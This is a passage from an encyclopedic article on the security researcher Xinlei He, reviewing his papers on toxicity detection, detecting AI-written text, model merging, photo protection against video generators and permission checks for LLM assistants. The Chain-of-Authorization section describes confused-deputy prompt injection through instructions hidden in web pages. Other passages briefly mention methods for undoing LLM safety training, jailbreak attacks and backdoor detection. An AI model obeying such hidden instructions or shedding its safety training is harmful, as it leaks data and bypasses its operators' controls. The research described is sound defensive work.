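| HateCheck | 0.784 | 0.841 | 0.646 |
| SBIC | 0.669 | 0.844 | 0.534 |
| MHS | 0.790 | 0.775 | 0.733 |

He and colleagues conclude that prompt tuning beats the existing classifiers by about 10 percentage points. The comparison favours their method, because each prefix was trained on examples from the dataset it was tested on and Perspective was not. The datasets define toxicity differently (one covers hateful tweets about politicians, another offensive posts from fringe sites), so a prefix can gain a lot just by learning its dataset's definition. When the training and test datasets differed, Perspective scored higher in 19 of 20 combinations.

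The paper shows that adapting to a new definition takes little training data, which could help a moderator facing a new kind of abuse. With only 500 training examples, T5-base averaged 0.760 on four of the datasets, against about 0.737 for Perspective. Accuracy on 100 toxic posts fell only from 98% to 97% when the team misspelled the toxic words by repeating letters or inserting spaces.

To find toxic words, the model rewrites the text without them, and a simple program compares the result with the original. T5-large effectively tied with the best existing method, SPAN-BERT, with an F1-score of 0.643 against 0.640. The team stress that prompt tuning took 838 seconds and SPAN-BERT 3,334, but they trained SPAN-BERT for 100 passes through the data and the prefix for five. Per pass, prompt tuning was about five times slower. It was also easier to fool on this task, missing some or all of the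 toxic words in 38 of 100 texts with altered spelling.

The team examined 100 texts on which the model's answer differed from the human labels, and attributed 47 of the differences to labeling errors. In one case the annotators had marked "stupid" as toxic but missed "idiots", which the model found.

For rewriting, the team used Perspective to score the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. On the ParaDetox dataset, T5-large lowered the average toxicity from 0.775 to 0.213. DetoxBART, a model fine-tuned for this task, reached 0.180, and human rewrites reached 0.166. The gap between the two models was much wider on a smaller dataset, where DetoxBART scored 0.242 and T5-large scored 0.396.

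Xinlei He and colleagues argue that prompt tuning keeps more of the original meaning, and its rewrites do score higher on similarity to the original. But a model can raise that score by changing less. Of the 88 ParaDetox rewrites that remained highly toxic, 52 were exact copies of the input. The claim that prompt tuning also produces more fluent text holds for only one of the three T5 models on ParaDetox, and for none on the smaller dataset.

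### MGTBench: detecting machine-generated text

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 created demand for tools that could tell its writing from a person's. Researchers had built several, but had tested them on different texts and models, so nobody could say which worked best. In March 2023, Xinlei He, again as first author, released MGTBench, a common test for these detectors, with his colleagues Xinyue Shen, Zeyuan Chen, Backes and Zhang.

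*MGTBench* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 detectors of machine-generated text on student essays, short stories and news articles. It used 1,000 human texts of each kind, along with texts on the same subjects generated by six language models, including ChatGPT and Claude.

Eight of the detectors use statistics from a language model, in this case GPT-2. The simplest, Log-Likelihood, averages how predictable each word $w_i$ is, given the words before it:

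$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Machine-generated text tends to score higher because language models favour likely words. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and measures how far its score falls, on the theory that a model's own writing is close to a peak. The other five detectors are classifiers that learn from examples of human and machine writing. These are some of the F1-scores for essays:

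| Detector | ChatGPT | Claude | StableLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Likelihood | 0.968 | 0.834 | 0.665 |
| DetectGPT | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.704 |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 0.980 | 0.870 | 0.486 |
| OpenAI Detector | 0.353 | 0.009 | 0.774 |
| ChatGPT Detector | 0.742 | 0.057 | 0.491 |
| LM Detector | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.997 |

The team trained the LM Detector, a small version of the language model BERT with an extra layer, on the same kind of essays, by the same model, that they tested it on. They used the OpenAI and ChatGPT detectors as downloaded. The LM Detector clearly led in this comparison, but those two detectors matched or beat it after similar training. OpenAI had built its detector for GPT-2, so its failure on Claude is not surprising. GPTZero's scores are less certain than the others because the team paid to run it on only an eighth of the test texts.

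Log-Likelihood needs very little training data. With ten examples, it reached an F1-score of 0.967 on essays by the model ChatGLM, compared with 0.970 with the full training set. It also worked well when the language model changed, but less well when the subject changed. When trained on news, it scored 0.938 on essays and 0.335 on stories. Most detectors did better on longer texts, up to about 200 words.

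The team also tried to identify which of the six models, if any, had written a text. The statistical detectors did poorly at this because texts from different models get overlapping scores. On essays, the LM Detector scored 0.927, while GLTR, a detector based on how highly GPT-2 ranks each word, scored 0.387.

None of these results involved attempts to evade detection. He and colleagues also tested three ways of disguising ChatGPT's essays. Paraphrasing every sentence lowered Log-Likelihood's score from 0.968 to about 0.75, and inserting random spaces lowered it to about 0.22. Neither affected the LM Detector, but small changes designed to mislead detectors cut its score from 0.993 to about 0.02. A student willing to edit could therefore have evaded the best detector in the study, which is a strong reason not to treat such a tool's result as proof of cheating.

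Three years after MGTBench, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MGTEVAL*, still found evaluations of detectors "fragmented across datasets, preprocessing, attacks, and metrics", and built another platform to address this. By the time ACM CCS accepted MGTBench in May 2024, Xinlei He had moved to Guangzhou, where he continued to work on text detectors.

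## Assistant professor at HKUST (Guangzhou), from 2024: group, research and honours

Xinlei He gave a seminar at HKUST (Guangzhou) on 1 November 2023, less than three months after defending his thesis. In the talk, *Secure Self-supervised Learning*, he summarised his work on models trained on unlabelled data, for example by contrastive learning, and covered membership and attribute inference, model stealing and copyright protection. The university's Data Science and Analytics and Internet of Things Thrusts (its name for departments) hosted the seminar. He became an assistant professor in both in February 2024, so the seminar was probably part of his recruitment.

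He then advertised for research assistants and for doctoral students to start in autumn 2025. In August 2025 the Internet of Things Thrust at HKUST(GZ) announced a course on privacy and security threats to foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The announcement's headline doesn't name the teacher, but the subject suggests that Xinlei He taught it.

He appears to have since moved to Wuhan University, in central China. *IPV-Bench* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) and *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both list him there, and the second names the university's Institute for Math and AI. Neither paper gives his position or start date. He still works with people in Guangzhou, including his six co-authors on *IPV-Bench*, though the paper doesn't identify any of them as his students.

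Xinlei He has also become the last author on some papers, a position that in computer science usually goes to the project's senior researcher. On the CISPA papers, that was often Yang Zhang. Xinlei He was last author of a study of text detectors at the data-mining conference KDD in 2025, with co-authors from Fudan, CISPA and Guangzhou, and last and corresponding author of IPV-Bench. His other work from this period includes PEFTGuard, a tool for finding backdoors in the small add-ons used to fine-tune language models, and a study that tracked AI-generated text on social media.

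### Merged and misaligned language models

Several of the papers were joint work with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tianshuo Cong, who had led SSLGuard, was at Tsinghua by 2024 and was first author of *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024). Xinlei He was fourth of its nine authors.

Merging combines the weights of several models into one, which can have the skills of all of them. This is much cheaper than training a new model, but someone could merge other people's published models and sell the result as original work. To prove such a theft, an owner can use a watermark or a fingerprint, another kind of identifying mark. Cong and colleagues found that fingerprints can survive merging but current watermarks do not. They argue that designers of such protections should test them against merging. SSLGuard's training had simulated only model stealing.

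*Have You Merged My Model?* appeared in October 2024 at the first LAMPS, a workshop on the privacy and safety of large AI systems held alongside ACM CCS. Cong and co-author Anyu Wang both report online that it won the best paper award. The workshop website, by ACM (2024), includes the paper in its programme but doesn't mention the award. It also lists Cong and Xinlei He on the programme committee, which reviews submissions. Workshop committees commonly include people who have submitted papers, and they normally don't let members handle their own. An award at a new workshop is a smaller honour than one at the main conference.

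*Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) evaluated existing methods of undoing a language model's safety training and the team's own new ones. He was third of its six authors, and the other five were from Tsinghua. The NDSS Symposium (2025) accepted it as a full paper, so he had now published at all four of the main security conferences. He has also co-authored jailbreak attacks.

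### IPV-Bench: protecting photographs from video generators

Image-to-video models can turn one photograph of a person into a convincing fake video. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by making small changes to a photograph before its owner posts it. The changes are meant to be hard to see but to spoil any video a model makes from the picture. IPV-Bench put these methods through a common test, as MGTBench had done for text detectors.

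If $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ the change and $G$ the video generator, the owner wants

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{D}\big(G(x+\delta),\,G(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how different the two videos are. The condition limits how far any single value in the image may move. The team set $\varepsilon$ at 16/255, so a pixel with a red value of 100, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, could end up anywhere between 84 and 116.

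Li and colleagues tested five methods on 500 images, 100 each of faces, artworks, animals, natural scenes and objects. They made more than 22,000 videos using three generators with downloadable weights (SVD, Wan2.2 and SkyReels-V2) and one commercial service, Seedance.

The team's main measure was Fréchet Video Distance, which compares the statistical properties of two sets of videos. Even two random samples of ordinary videos differ a little on this measure, so the team calculated the distance between pairs of random samples from the unprotected videos and set a "noise floor" at the value that 95% of pairs fell below. They counted a protection method as working only if its distance exceeded this floor.

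| Method | Designed to prevent | Visible damage to the image (LPIPS; 0 is none) | Generators disrupted, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2VGuard | Video generation | 0.093 | 1 (Wan2.2) |
| EditShield | Image editing | 0.180 | 0 |
| PhotoGuard | Image editing | 0.200 | 0 |
| VGMShield | Video generation | 0.243 | 1 (SVD, barely) |
| Mist | Image editing | 0.358 | 2 (Wan2.2 and SVD) |

Only four of the 20 combinations exceeded the floor, and the largest was about 1.6 times the floor. No method affected Seedance. On two of the generators, random noise of the same strength did at least as well as every purpose-built method.

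Li and colleagues describe the 16 failures as statistically indistinguishable from no protection, which is probably too strong. The protected and unprotected videos start from the same 500 images, but the two random samples used to set the floor contain different mixes of images, which alone pushes them further apart. The floor is therefore probably too high and could miss a weak effect. Even so, a slight shift in the average would be little help to someone worried about a fake video, who needs the protection to ruin that particular video.

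The team also conclude that there is a trade-off between leaving the image intact and disrupting the video. Mist fits this, since it disrupted the most generators and did the most visible damage. I2VGuard fits less well, because it changed the image least and still worked on Wan2.2, while PhotoGuard did twice as much damage without measurably disrupting the video. With five methods and four successes, there is little evidence for a general trade-off. It seems a more serious problem that protection against one generator often fails against another, because the owner of a photograph can't know which generator someone will use.

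An attacker can also process the picture first. The team tested JPEG compression, added noise, and conversion to H.264 video and back. All three require little effort, and two happen routinely when people share pictures and videos online. The team used the 150 images that produced the most movement, expecting disruption to be easiest to see there. Of 15 combinations of method and generator, 12 had no measurable effect even before any processing. Mist's effect on SVD disappeared under all three treatments. I2VGuard's effect on Wan2.2 survived all three, so the abstract's claim that simple preprocessing breaks the few effective cases is too strong.

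The changes were hardest to see in artworks, where fine detail hides them (average LPIPS 0.17), and easiest in natural scenes with large smooth areas (0.27). But no kind of picture was clearly easier to protect. One measure of disruption ranked faces first, another natural scenes and a third objects. The ranking that put objects first was almost the same when the team applied no protection, so it reflected differences between the videos themselves.

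### Chain-of-Authorization: who may see what

Suppose a company's staff use an assistant built on a language model that can read every department's documents. If someone in sales asks about a colleague's salary, the model has the payroll file and nothing in its design stops it from answering. A related danger is the "confused deputy", a program with extensive privileges that someone with few privileges tricks into acting for them. They might do this by hiding instructions in a web page that the program reads.

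Yang Li and colleagues trained models to check permissions before they answer. Li and the corresponding author, Ke Xu, are at Tsinghua, and Xinlei He was third of the six authors. Their system attaches labels to the question ($C_q$), the documents ($C_e$), the tools ($C_g$) and the user ($C_u$). The user may have an answer only if their labels cover everything the answer requires:

$$C_q \cup C_e \cup C_g \subseteq C_u$$

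The system puts the user's labels in the system prompt, which the user can't edit directly. Before answering, the model has to write out a short piece of reasoning in three steps. In the salary example:

1. It works out what the answer requires, which is the "payroll" label.
2. It identifies what the user has, which is only "sales".
3. It decides that the user isn't authorised, and refuses.

If $X$ is the input, $T$ the reasoning and $Y$ the answer, the model produces them in the order

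$$\pi_\theta(Y,T \mid X) = \pi_\theta(T \mid X)\;\pi_\theta(Y \mid X,T)$$

so the answer depends on the decision that comes before it. The team fine-tuned the models on three kinds of example: users with the right labels, who got an answer; users with some labels but not the right ones, who got a refusal; and members of the public, who also got a refusal. The second kind matters because a model could otherwise learn to trust anyone who has any label at all.

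They report that almost no unauthorised requests succeeded. A model that refused everyone would also achieve that, so they measured how accurately the models answered authorised users. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning (first figure) with Chain-of-Authorization (second figure), in per cent:

| Dataset | Source of the answer | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | The model's own knowledge | 61.8 → 59.6 | 68.2 → 67.8 | 67.5 → 69.0 |
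| MMLU | The model's own knowledge | 59.5 → 56.4 | 69.5 → 62.9 | 67.3 → 57.0 |
| SQuAD | Documents | 86.6 → 84.7 | 89.5 → 86.1 | 89.7 → 83.2 |
| CovidQA | Documents | 63.2 → 60.9 | 67.6 → 62.1 | 66.0 → 57.9 |
| Mobile-Actions | Tools | 95.2 → 94.5 | 95.3 → 95.0 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

Li and colleagues' description of the two as "nearly identical" is fair for tool use, where the largest loss was under one percentage point, but not for Mistral-7B on MMLU, which lost ten points. Averaged over the five datasets, the loss was 2.0 points for Qwen, 3.2 for Llama and 4.6 for Mistral. Rival methods often did much worse. For example, sudoLM scored 14.8% on SQuAD with the Llama model.

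It's less clear why a language model should make this decision. When documents and tools already carry labels, a few lines of ordinary code can check them against the user's labels and withhold a forbidden document before the model sees it. No prompt can change the result of that check, and the model can't leak a document it never received. The paper's comparison doesn't settle the question. On SQuAD, the method that filtered documents scored almost exactly the same as a model without fine-tuning, which suggests that the team paired the filter with such a model. A filter in front of a fine-tuned model would be a stronger baseline.

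Chain-of-Authorization is easier to justify when the restricted information is in the model's own weights, because there is no document to withhold and the label a question requires has to be inferred from its wording. Even then, a company with serious secrets would do well to use the method as a second line of defence and keep its most sensitive material out of the training data.

### Survey and service

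Xinlei He is first author of *Artificial intelligence security and privacy: a survey*, in *Science China Information Sciences*. The paper has 29 authors from many of China's AI security groups. Two of them, Qian Wang and Lingchen Zhao, are at Wuhan University, so he had probably worked with people there before he changed affiliation.

He has also reviewed for the conferences where he publishes. In 2022, while still a doctoral student, he sat on the programme committee of ESORICS, a European security conference. In 2024 he sat on the committees of three other security conferences, IEEE S&P, AsiaCCS and ACSAC, and of LAMPS.
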